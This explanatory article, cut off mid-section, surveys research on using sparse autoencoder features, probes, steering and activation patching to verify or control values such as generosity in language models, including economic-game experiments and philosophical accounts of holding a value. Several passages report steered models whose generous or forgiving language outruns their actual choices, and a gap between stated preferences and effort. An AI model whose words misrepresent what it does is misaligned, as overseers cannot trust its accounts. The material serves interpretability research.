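# Whether internal features can verify or control values in language models

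## What are internal features, and what is meant by a model's values?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers design the training procedure but do not directly specify what the network learns. Interpretability research tries to find out what it has learned by studying the computation inside the network as well as the text it produces. Researchers have found patterns inside models that are associated with values such as generosity, honesty or respect for tradition, and have changed the models' behavior by altering those patterns. It is still unclear how much this establishes about a model's values.

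In the Dictator Game, a standard experiment in economics, a player receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Suppose two language models get the same prompt and both give away 50 dollars. One may have learned a general pattern of sharing that carries over to other situations, while the other may be reacting to the wording of the prompt, which resembles published descriptions of the game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises this worry about models' altruistic choices in general. A developer cannot tell from the identical answers which model will still share when the stakes are higher, or when it has to divide credit for a piece of work instead of money.

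Testing with more prompts would help and is a sensible place to start, but nobody can test every situation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that two models with the same inputs and outputs can run on very different computations, with one relying on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. These limits of testing are why researchers are interested in looking inside models.

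### Activations, layers and directions

A language model processes each token by passing a long list of numbers through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, the openly available model that Zhang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers. The numbers at a given layer and token are called activations. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the list at one position. Each part adds its result to the list, so the activations at any layer are a running total of everything computed up to that point. Researchers with access to the model can record or change the activations while it runs.

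A single number in the list tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time mostly fails. Researchers therefore treat the whole list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and look for directions in that space. A direction is also a list of numbers (a vector). To measure how far an activation extends along a direction of length 1, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.

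The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that is well supported for some concepts. For others, experiments have found curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces instead of the straight line the hypothesis predicts. They also caution that even if researchers find a direction for refusing harmful requests, for example, the model may encode refusal elsewhere too. The same caution applies to any "generosity direction".

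### Sparse autoencoders

Someone who searches for directions by hand finds only what they thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone. It rewrites each activation h as a sum:

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + e

Here each d is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's strength on the current token (zero or positive), b is a fixed offset, and e is the error, which is what the other terms don't reproduce. Training pushes the autoencoder towards a small error and few active features, but doesn't specify which features it should find.

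Take a toy model whose activations have only three numbers, and set the offset to zero. On some token the activation is (2.5, 3.1, 2.2). The dictionary holds a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which tends to be active in texts about sharing, and another with direction (0, 0, 1), active in texts about money. The autoencoder gives the sharing feature a strength of 4, the money feature a strength of 2, and every other feature zero:

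4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.4, 3.2, 2.0)

The error is what remains, (0.1, −0.1, 0.2).

Real errors are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and their sums explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The rest, up to 35 per cent, stayed in the error term, where searching the dictionary cannot find it. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

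After a feature is found, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and proposes a label. Templeton and colleagues separately tested whether the labelled concept is present when the feature is active (specificity) and whether changing the feature changes behaviour in a way that fits the label (influence). They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature activates when the concept is present. This is a problem for verifying values, because if a feature labelled "deception" stays at zero, the model may be honest, or the feature may not detect the kind of deception involved.

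### Probes, steering and patching

To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then collects the model's activations on texts that have it and texts that lack it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier is usually linear. It computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w a learned direction and b a learned constant, and turns the result into a probability. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a set of linear probes without known labels, in which the encoder detects and the decoder generates.

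A probe shows an association, but it may be with something other than the intended value. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write example texts for and against the value "security". When they simply asked for such texts, words like "online", "digital" and "financial" filled the positive examples, and only 3 of the 25 most frequent context words on each side appeared on both. A classifier trained on these texts would have learned something closer to computer security than to security as a value. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite every positive text into a negative one with the same setting and sentence structure, after which the two sides shared 17 of the 25 words.

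Even a well-trained probe can detect information in the activations that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues therefore treat high probe accuracy as evidence that the information is present and as a source of hypotheses that still need causal tests.

Steering is one such test. While the model runs, the researcher adds a scaled vector to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v may be a probe's direction, an SAE feature, or the difference between average activations on two kinds of text. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. In the toy model, adding 2 times the sharing direction turns (2.5, 3.1, 2.2) into (3.7, 4.7, 2.2). The measurement along that direction rises from 3.98 to 5.98. This rise would happen whatever the direction meant, so only a change in the model's answers counts as a finding. Jin and colleagues check the two separately. They calculate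 the smallest push that makes their probe detect the target value, then have GPT-4o judge whether the steered model's answers prioritize that value.

Activation patching replaces activations instead of adding to them. Zhang and colleagues run the Dictator Game under two prompts that differ in one word, "generous" or "selfish". They record the strengths of selected features in the generous run, write them into the selfish run at the same layer and token, and check whether the amount given away goes up. They also patch from the selfish run into the generous one. If the amount changes, those features are enough to shift the answer under those prompts. The features may still play a part even if it doesn't change, because another pathway in the model can carry the same information.

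Patching needs a matched second run to copy from, whereas steering can be used on any prompt. However, a large α can produce activations that ordinary text never does, and the output then tends to degrade. Both methods show how a change affects the answer, but they don't fully explain what happens in between.

### Three ways to measure values from behaviour

Here, a value is a lasting tendency, across situations, to treat some outcomes or ways of acting as better than others. Rival accounts add further conditions or drop any requirement about the model's internals, but all of them need behaviour to compare with those internals. There are three common ways to obtain this behavioural evidence.

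One can ask the model what it values, for instance by having it rate how important helping strangers is. But training may have shaped how the model describes itself without shaping much else about it.

Researchers can also make the model choose between options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present two states of the world, ask the model which it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B" as a reply. They call the results stated preferences because the prompt asks for a preference outright. But the model never names a value, so the researchers infer one from a large number of choices.

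Finally, one can watch what the model does in a task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the model produces work for a competition after being told that a sponsor will fund a certain outcome if the work wins. Two versions of the prompt differ only in that outcome, which the model's earlier choices rank high in one version and low in the other. Judges compare the two pieces of work in both orders. If the ranking guided effort, the work done for the preferred outcome should win more often. The paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", so a model's choices may not match its behavior.

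### From choices to a fitted utility

Thousands of A-or-B answers are hard to read directly. A fitted utility condenses them into a score for each option. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ with a spread σ, following the bell curve of a normal distribution. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

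P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose x is "a stranger receives 50 dollars" and y is "you receive 50 dollars", and a researcher asks a model to choose between them 20 times. The model picks x 9 times out of 10 when x is option A, and 7 times out of 10 when x is option B. Because language models often favour one position, Mazeika and colleagues swap the order and pool the counts, which here gives 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. Suppose also that the fit over all pairs gives x an average of μ = 1.0 and a spread of σ = 0.6, and gives y μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8. The averages differ by 0.8 and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, so the predicted share is Φ(0.8), or about 0.79, which is close to the observed 80 per cent. If both spreads were twice as large and the averages stayed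 the same, the prediction would be Φ(0.4), or about 0.66, a much weaker preference.

In practice, a computer starts from the observed probabilities and adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted probabilities match them as well as possible. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers 144 scenarios and reports all 10,296 pairs, with ten queries each. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which would make 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones.

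If the scores accurately predict choices on pairs that weren't used to fit them, one consistent ranking accounts for most of the choices. Researchers disagree about how much this consistency reveals about a model's values. The scores also have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every μ, or doubling every μ and σ, leaves all the predictions unchanged. A score of 1.0 in one model therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 1.0 in another.

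### Schwartz's circle of values

Fitted utilities rank particular outcomes. Describing broader values, such as benevolence or tradition, requires a list of them, and much of the work on language models uses the list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory of basic human values has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). They form a circle in that order, so universalism is next to self-direction.

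The theory's main claim is that neighbouring values on the circle rest on compatible motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Power and achievement are neighbours because both concern one's standing among other people. Power tends to conflict with universalism, and a taste for novelty with security and tradition. Jin and colleagues target the ten values and find a separate direction for each. If models shared the human arrangement, a push towards benevolence might also weaken power, and this side effect would be part of how the values are related. Schwartz's circle describes people, however, so the arrangement in a model has to be measured.

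### Verifying and controlling

Verifying a value means getting good evidence that a model has it, even in situations nobody has tested. Controlling a value means reliably setting how strongly it guides behaviour, without causing unwanted changes elsewhere. For the two generous models, verification would give grounds to expect them to keep sharing. Control would mean being able to make them share more or less without changing, say, their arithmetic.

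A feature that is useful for detecting what a text contains may not be useful for steering the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) tested this for SAE features in two sizes of Gemma-2, an open model from Google, sampling 100 features from every layer. Each feature received an input score, which measures whether the tokens that activate it are the same tokens its direction promotes, and an output score, which measures how much more likely those tokens become when the feature is amplified. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the layers mostly tracked the text, and those in the last third mostly changed the output.

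Two of their examples illustrate the split. A feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" but was no use for steering. Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had no real effect on a story, and amplifying it strongly filled the story with the word "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. The tokens that activated it most included none of the hair words it promoted, so a researcher who chose features by those tokens would not have picked it.

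These scores concern single words, but a model's values show more in its decisions than in the words it favours, so the size of the split may differ for value features. A feature that scores low on both measures can still affect the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes features that change which earlier tokens the model attends to but don't match any recognisable token.

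An intervention can also work for reasons nobody has identified. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may shift several features at once or act through an unintended pathway. A vector that raises giving in the Dictator Game could in principle do so by favouring larger numbers, in which case the researcher would control the allocation without having learned anything about generosity. Understanding a mechanism correctly does not guarantee control over it either, because other parts of the model can compensate for the change. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the effects of steering varied with the input and the phrasing and sometimes ran against the intended direction. A vector that makes a model more generous under one wording could therefore make it less generous under another.

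## What did researchers find when they looked for generosity inside a model?

In the Dictator Game, a player divides money between themselves and a stranger, who can't reject the split or return the favour. A player who cares only about money should therefore keep everything, so economists usually read any gift as a sign of altruism. People may also give out of a sense of fairness or to avoid feeling guilty.

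A person's gift in the game is informative because it costs them money. A language model has no money to lose, so its gift has a cost only within the prompt. But a researcher can rerun the model with one word of the prompt changed and record all its activations as it answers, which nobody can do with a person. Zhang and colleagues used this method to search for the features behind a model's giving.

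### How one word led to 2,048 features

The researchers studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model it was a decision maker paired with another player and asked it to divide 100 dollars by replying with a single whole number, the amount for the other player. Under this neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4 per cent on average. When they called it "a generous decision maker", the average was 49.1 per cent, and when they called it a selfish one, the average fell to 22.1 per cent.

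Zhang and colleagues calculated these averages from the model's probabilities for the next token, without sampling any answers. They took the ten most likely tokens, kept the ones that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and computed the mean. Suppose "50" has a probability of 0.60, "0" has 0.10, "40" has 0.05, and the other seven tokens aren't valid amounts. The probabilities of the three valid amounts add up to 0.75, so the mean gift is (0.60 × 50 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × 40) / 0.75, or about 43 dollars.

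This method avoids sampling noise and detects small shifts. But it captures only the answer the model would give immediately, and a model that reasons first could decide differently. The rescaling can also hide damage. If an intervention reduced the total probability of valid amounts from 0.75 to 0.05, the mean could stay at 43 dollars even though the model would rarely give a valid amount.

To find features, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer, and subtracted the selfish run from the generous run at every layer:

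δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

They then scored each sparse autoencoder feature by how far this difference extends along the feature's direction d:

A = δ · d

In the toy model with three numbers per activation, if the generous run gives (2.5, 3.1, 2.2) and the selfish run gives (1.5, 1.1, 2.1), then δ is (1.0, 2.0, 0.1). The sharing feature, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), scores 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, while the money feature, with direction (0, 0, 1), scores 0.1. A high score means that swapping the persona word moved the activations along that direction, but it doesn't measure whether the feature affects the answer.

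A feature could score highly because of a quirk in one prompt, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation on eight variants of the prompt pair. Some changed the sum to 20, 70 or 128 dollars, some used the adjectives "prosocial" and "egoistic", and others reworded the task, for example by asking the model to "allocate" the money. The researchers shortlisted up to 1,000 active features with the largest absolute scores for each layer and each of the nine prompt pairs. They kept only features that were on all nine shortlists and had scores with the same sign every time. They then ranked these features by average score and selected the top 2,048, which are concentrated in the middle layers, especially around layer 20.

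Each layer's dictionary has 64 features for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, or about 8.4 million features across the 32 layers. The 2,048 selected features are 0.024 per cent of these. This small percentage is a poor guide to how much of the model's computation is involved, because most of a dictionary's features are inactive on any given token.

### Generosity, or the answer itself?

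Generosity is hard to isolate at the last token of the prompt, because the model is about to write a number and the two personas lead to different numbers. The difference δ therefore mixes whatever the model has computed about being generous with whatever it has computed about writing "50" instead of "0", and the score can't separate them.

Zhang and colleagues examined the features with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a feature's direction and lists the tokens that the feature would promote. One feature in layer 28 promotes "zero", "0" and "Zero", and another in layer 20 promotes "intermediate" and "middle". The researchers used keywords to sort the features into a strategy group, with words such as "nothing", "half", "equal" and "50", and a sentiment group, with words such as "sorry", "reluctant", "guilt" and "happy". Patching the strategy features substantially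 changed the amount given, while patching the sentiment features had almost no effect.

So the features that mattered promote words for the possible answers. This would happen if the model represented a fair division and then picked the matching number, but also if the persona word led more or less straight to the number. The variants with other sums help a little to distinguish these explanations. Half of 70 is 35, so a feature that only promoted "50" should have had trouble passing the screen. But the selfish answer is zero whatever the sum, so a feature that only promoted "0" could still have passed.

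An experiment on a different game suggests how strong answer features can be. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, steered the small open model Gemma-2B in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect, and a player gets the best payoff by defecting while the other cooperates. The prompt called cooperation "green" and defection "blue". Adding a feature that is active on the idea of sacrifice gave an average probability of defection of 22 per cent, and subtracting it gave 69 per cent. But the features for the plain words "green" and "blue" also changed the choices strongly. A feature for "trust", which one might expect to be central to this game, wasn't active on the prompt, and steering with it moved defection only between 47 and 50 per cent. A large effect on a choice is therefore weak evidence that a feature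 has anything to do with values, and even a fitting label is a poor guide to whether steering with the feature will change the choice.

Chojnacki also looked for features that kept the combined probability of "green" and "blue" close to 1 under steering. A check like this would detect damage that rescaled probabilities can hide.

### What patching changed

Before patching, Zhang and colleagues divided the features in a way that draws on psychology, where "System 1" is a name for fast, intuitive thinking and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking. They ran the model on 30 questions from each of six benchmarks. Three of these, on common misconceptions, social stereotypes and the sentiment of film reviews, counted as System 1 tasks. The other three, which include school mathematics and multi-step reasoning, counted as System 2. If a feature was active on n₁ questions of the first kind and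 n₂ of the second, its index was

D = (n₂ − n₁) / (n₂ + n₁)

which runs from −1 to 1. Of the 2,048 features, 983 were active often enough to rank. The bottom third became the System 1 features and the top third the System 2 features.

The researchers then ran the generous prompt and overwrote groups of features with their values from the selfish run. Without this patching, the model gave 49.1 per cent.

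| Features patched | Number | Mean giving | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 2,048 | 30.5% | −18.6 |
| System 1 and System 2 | 655 | 30.3% | −18.8 |
| System 2 only | 328 | 38.8% | −10.3 |
| System 1 only | 327 | 48.1% | −1.0 |
| Random unclassified features | 327 | about 48.5% | about −0.5 |

The random set is a useful comparison because its features had also passed the screen, with high and consistent scores. Patching them changed giving by about half a point, and the other 1,393 candidates together made only a small difference. A high score therefore did not guarantee that a feature affected giving, so the researchers needed patching to test for an effect.

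The two personas are 27 points apart, and patching all the candidates closed 18.6 of those points, or about 70 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as features that failed the screen or the part of the activations that the autoencoders don't reproduce.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that System 2 features influence the final allocation more directly than System 1 features. Patching System 2 features alone lowers giving by 10.3 points, while patching System 1 features alone lowers it by 1.0. But System 1 features still matter, because patching both groups together lowers giving by 18.8 points, more than the 11.3-point sum of the separate effects. When only one group is patched, the other may keep supplying the original information.

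The result also doesn't show that the model deliberates about fairness. System 1 features are more common in layers 13 to 21, and System 2 features in layers 21 to 26, closer to the output. Many of the benchmark questions used to define System 2 features are arithmetic problems, so some features may qualify only because they help produce numbers. Zhang and colleagues call the labels descriptive and don't claim that the model has the corresponding human processes.

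Patching also worked in the opposite direction, with generous values raising giving under the selfish prompt. The features are therefore sufficient to shift the answer, but these results don't show that they are necessary. Inserting selfish values lowered giving, but that patch both removes the generous values and adds a state that favours keeping the money. A test of necessity would suppress the features under the neutral prompt, without inserting selfish values, and check whether the model still shares.

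That test matters because the researchers selected all of these features using an instruction to play a character. The features show how the model responds to the word "generous" or "selfish". A model could have a separate habit of splitting money evenly when nobody has mentioned generosity, and the search would have missed any features behind that habit that didn't change with the persona word.

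### Does the effect carry over to other games?

To steer the model under a prompt with no persona, Zhang and colleagues built a vector for each layer by multiplying the direction of every System 1 and System 2 feature by the change in its strength between the two personas, and adding up the results:

f = Δf₁d₁ + Δf₂d₂ + …

The researchers added αf to the model's activations, with α between −3 and 3. Positive values of α concentrated the probability on an even split, and negative values moved it towards zero.

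In this game, the model already gave away an average of 46.4 per cent in the neutral condition, which left little room for an increase. Even an explicit instruction to be generous raised the average by only 2.7 points, while an instruction to be selfish lowered it by 24.3. So the game mostly shows that a researcher can use the vector to make the model more selfish. At the "generous" end of the scale, the model split the money equally rather than giving most of it away.

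In the Trust Game, a player sends part of 100 dollars to someone else, the amount triples, and the recipient may return some of it. Llama sent 16.4 per cent without steering, 43.2 per cent with α = 1 and 2.8 per cent with α = −1. Zhang and colleagues also report shifts in the expected directions in the Public Goods Game, where four players contribute to a common pot, and in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. They report the same for versions of the Dictator Game where the recipient gets a quarter of the amount given or four times that amount. The vector came only from a prompt about dividing money between two people, so these results are evidence that its effect extends beyond that prompt.

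The effect of steering on other kinds of choices is less clear. Someone may send more money in the Trust Game out of kindness, because they expect a good return, or because they don't mind taking a risk. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran two further tasks in which no other person benefits. One tests risk-taking: the model divides 100 dollars between a safe option and an asset that pays double or nothing with equal probability. The other tests patience: the model chooses how much to take today and how much to invest for a return of 10 per cent after a year. They plot the steered answers in an appendix without giving averages, and connect them to evidence that people's social, risk and time preferences are correlated.

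This connection only makes sense if the vector also changed these choices, which would be evidence that it isn't specific to generosity. The model might link generosity with patience and a taste for risk, as people do to some extent. A less interesting explanation is that the tasks share a format. In the Dictator, Trust and Public Goods games and in both investment tasks, the answer is how much of a sum the player hands over or invests. A vector that favoured larger amounts, or amounts nearer the middle, would make the model look generous, trusting, patient and willing to take risks.

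Zhang and colleagues tested whether their vector simply shifts numbers by applying it to three reasoning puzzles with whole-number answers. One asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost 12 dollars together and the bat costs 10 dollars more than the ball. Steering hardly changed the answers. This makes a general push towards larger numbers unlikely, but each puzzle has one correct answer and nothing to divide, so the result is little evidence about whether the vector pushes towards larger shares of a sum. In all nine prompt pairs, the number was the other player's share. A better control would ask how many dollars the model keeps. A generosity vector should lower that number, while a larger-share vector should raise it.

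### A vector from moral dilemmas

Some of these doubts arise because the vector was extracted from the same game used to test it. Sun and Zhang (2026) avoided this in *Persona Vectors in Games*, which studied a different open model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They had another language model write 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving, volunteering and helping coworkers. They collected answers to each dilemma under five instructions to put others first and five to put self-interest first, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored less than 50. The altruism vector is the average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer at layer 20 of 28. Because it comes from written answers to varied questions, it is unlikely to encode a particular split of 100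 dollars.

Without steering, Qwen gave 15 dollars on average in the Dictator Game. With the vector added at a strength of 3, it gave 55 dollars, more than half of what it had. Steering also made it cooperate more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The answer in that game isn't an amount of money, so a preference for larger numbers can't be the whole explanation in this model.

Subtracting the vector worked less well. Qwen became slightly more self-interested down to a strength of −2, but beyond that its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so moving away from one doesn't move the model toward the other. This is plausible, but there may be more mundane reasons. Qwen was already giving only 15 dollars, so it had little left to withhold, just as Llama, which already gave almost half, had little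 room to increase. Strong steering also made Qwen less coherent, which may explain some of the rise in offers. Its stated reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

Sun and Zhang also used the vector for measurement, which is closer to verifying a value than to controlling one. They had Qwen play the games under altruistic instructions, self-interested instructions or none, and measured how far its activations extended along the vector while it answered. Altruistic instructions produced higher readings, while self-interested instructions produced about the same readings as no instructions. Either Qwen is self-interested by default, which would fit its small gifts, or the vector registers altruism but not selfishness. In the second case, a developer couldn't tell from a low reading whether a model was indifferent or selfish.

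### When generous language outruns generous choices

Steering changed both Qwen's choices and its explanations of them. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a steering strength of −3 and almost never at a strength of 3, while "kind" went from zero to 1.1 times per answer. The wording sometimes changed without a matching change in the decision.

In the Apology Game, the model learns that it earlier caused another player to lose 100 dollars and must decide how much to pay in compensation. As the vector's strength rose from 0 to 5, the altruism ratings of Qwen's answers tripled, but the amount it offered rose by only 50 per cent. The two scales aren't directly comparable, so the different growth rates prove little by themselves. A second vector gave stronger evidence of a mismatch between the ratings and the offers.

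Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector by the same procedure and tested it in games where the other player had already done something wrong. In a Trust Game where that player had previously returned nothing, adding the vector raised the forgiveness ratings, but the model sent less money. Ratings and choices also moved in opposite directions in a game about paying to punish a player who had taken too much, and in one about choosing partners. In the Trust Game, the heavily steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" through small, careful transfers of around 30 dollars. Without steering, the model tended to express sympathy for the other player and focus on what it might gain by investing, and it sent more.

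Anyone who read only the ratings would conclude that steering had made the model treat the other player better, but in terms of money it treated them worse. This mismatch remains even if, as one could argue, the amount of money is a crude measure and a small transfer after a betrayal is forgiving enough.

This may be partly due to how the researchers made the vectors. They used answers that GPT-4.1-mini had rated as altruistic or forgiving, and those answers had no consequences beyond the words themselves. Such a vector probably captures the way forgiving people talk. GPT-4.1-mini also rated the results, which Sun and Zhang acknowledge may be circular. The amounts of money are safer evidence, since GPT-4.1-mini only had to extract them from the answers.

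Their last experiment separates how altruistic the model is from how altruistic it expects others to be. They made a vector for expected altruism, using instructions about how other people behave, and rewrote the games so that Qwen had to predict what the other player would give. This vector shifted Qwen's predictions more, and more consistently in the intended direction, than the original altruism vector did. The two vectors partly overlap. The researchers compared them only on predictions, so the results don't show how much changing the model's expectations alters what it gives.

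In the Llama results too, the rise in Trust Game investment from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent could come from greater generosity or from greater confidence that the other player will return some of the money. Zhang and colleagues steered the model's choices but didn't ask it to predict what the other player would return, so their data can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Characters and contexts in the same game

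How much a person gives in the Dictator Game depends on more than their generosity, and researchers who simulate people with language models want to know whether the same is true of the models. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, ran the game 1,000 times on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Zhang and colleagues used. Each prompt gave the player a random gender and an age from 20 to 60, and stated whether the player would meet the stranger afterwards. It also set either "give" rules, under which the player could only give money, up to 20 dollars, or "take" rules, which also allowed the player to take money from the stranger.

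As a control question, the model had to work out how much each player would end up with, and it answered correctly in only 571 of the 1,000 runs. This makes it harder to call the gifts generous, because in the other 43 per cent of runs the model didn't correctly state what its choice meant for either player. Ma analysed only the correct runs. In 65 per cent of them the model gave half of the 20 dollars, and in the rest it gave nothing, so on average it gave about 32 per cent of the money. The same model gave 46.4 per cent under Zhang and colleagues' neutral prompt, so even its ordinary level of giving depends heavily on how the prompt describes the game.

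The game's setup affected giving more than the persona did. The odds of giving anything were 2.9 times as high under the "give" rules as under the "take" rules, and 2.3 times as high when the players would meet. They were 1.24 times as high with a female persona, which could easily be chance, and age made no difference.

Ma then looked for these variables in the activations. The vector for gender is the average activation in runs with a female persona minus the average in runs with a male one, after removing what it shares with the vectors for the other variables. A decision vector, made in the same way, runs from giving nothing to giving 10 dollars. The vector for the rules pointed in almost the same direction as the decision vector and had by far the largest component along it. The gender vector was moderately aligned with the decision vector but had only a tiny component along it. The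 close match for the rules may be partly an artefact, because runs that ended in a gift more often had the "give" wording, so the decision vector includes some of the difference in wording.

The attempt to control the effect of gender is the weakest part of the study. Ma injected the gender vector at 61 strengths, from −30 to 30, in each of 31 layers, and each time measured how much more likely female personas were to give than male ones. Of these 1,891 combinations, 320 produced a statistically significant gender effect. Female personas gave more often in 315 of those, even when the injection was negative and should have had the opposite effect. The strength of the injection had almost no correlation with the size of the effect.

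Ma takes this as a sign of complex interactions inside the model, but a simpler explanation is that the injections did not change the effect of a female persona and the results varied by chance. In the unsteered runs, the regression coefficient for a female persona was 0.21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. If 0.21 is the true value and the injections did not change it, a rough calculation shows that about one repetition in five would still come out significant and positive, and almost none significant and negative. That is close to what the study found.

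The mathematics gives a reason to expect this. Before the injection, Ma kept only the part of the gender vector that lies along the decision vector:

projection = ((v · v_D) / (v_D · v_D)) × v_D

Here v is the gender vector and v_D is the decision vector. The result is a multiple of v_D whatever v is, so it retains nothing specific to gender, and the runs with male and female personas get the same push towards or away from giving. This could change how often the model gives overall, but there is no clear reason for it to change the difference between the personas.

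### What can be said about generosity in these models

Two groups, working with models from different developers, found that adding a vector can make a small language model give away more in the Dictator Game and several related games. One group started from a single word in a prompt about money and the other from essays on moral dilemmas, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one method. In Llama, patching a selected set of features also changed giving much more than patching a random set of the same size.

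The evidence that this is generosity is weaker. Llama's features came from the moment before it wrote its answer, and the most important ones make words for the answer more likely. Qwen's vector is more plausibly generosity, because it comes from a wider range of situations and affects cooperation as well as gifts. But the related forgiveness vector made Qwen sound more forgiving while it sent less money. Both altruism vectors were also derived using instructions to act in a certain way, so they may reflect the model's ability to play a generous character more than anything it does unprompted.

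Reliable control is some way off. Steering changed Llama's giving in both directions but worked properly in only one direction for Qwen, and the vector that raised Llama's gifts may also have changed how it invests. The experiments used only short games and vignettes, and none used the internal measurements to predict how an unsteered model would behave in a new situation. A developer who wants to know whether Llama will share credit for a piece of work would still have to test it on that.

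## Does a feature show that a model holds a value, or only that it represents one?

A language model that can write a convincing villain, summarise a war crimes trial or recognise that a request amounts to bullying must represent cruelty internally. A researcher who searched its activations would probably find a feature active in all three cases, and amplifying that feature might well make the model's text crueller. None of this would mean that the model favours cruelty. In the bullying case, the representation may even lead the model to refuse.

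Good values raise the same problem. A model may have a generosity feature because it tends to share, or only because its training text contained a lot about sharing. Telling these cases apart requires a view of what it means to hold a value, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Two accounts of holding a value

On a dispositional account, what an agent values depends on how it would act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) names Stalnaker and Marcus as influential defenders of this view. For Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A model that wants a stranger to receive 50 dollars can therefore pick the wrong option and still have the desire, if it is mistaken about which option pays the stranger.

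On a representational account, having a mental state requires an internal representation that plays the right role in the system. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) associates this view with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. It adds that rich representations inside a language model wouldn't be enough, because they might not play the right role in producing behavior. If they don't guide behavior stably across prompts, it is doubtful that they count as beliefs or desires. The paper also reports that Herrmann and Levinstein, who defend a representational account of belief for language models, consider the current evidence inconclusive.

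Both accounts concern belief and desire, but they extend naturally to values, and they differ on what internal evidence can show. For a dispositionalist like Stalnaker, two models that would act alike in every possible situation have the same values, even if their features differ. A feature can then only be a clue, though possibly a very useful one, to how the model would act in untested situations. Some dispositionalists also count dispositions to have other mental states, which would make the internals matter more directly. For a representationalist, holding a value consists partly in having a certain internal state, so two models with identical behavior could have different values, and we could find this out only by looking inside them.

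On both accounts, though, the cruelty feature is evidence of a value only if it has some connection to what the model would choose. How researchers find a feature therefore matters, because a search can pick out texts about a value, instructions to adopt one, or choices the model makes without being told what to prefer.

### Value neurons and value vectors

Most searches for values inside language models have used Schwartz's list. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, looked for individual neurons, the units of the feed-forward blocks, that are associated with Schwartz's four broad groups of values: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. They gave the model a description of someone with a value, or with its opposite, told it to forget who it was and immerse itself in that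 outlook, and had it answer questions about everyday situations. For each neuron, they calculated

δ = p⁺ − p⁻

where p⁺ is the share of prompts with the value on which the neuron was active, and p⁻ is the share for the opposite. They kept neurons for which δ was at least 3 percentage points in either direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were fewer than 0.4 per cent of the 14,336 neurons in each layer, mostly around the 15th layer.

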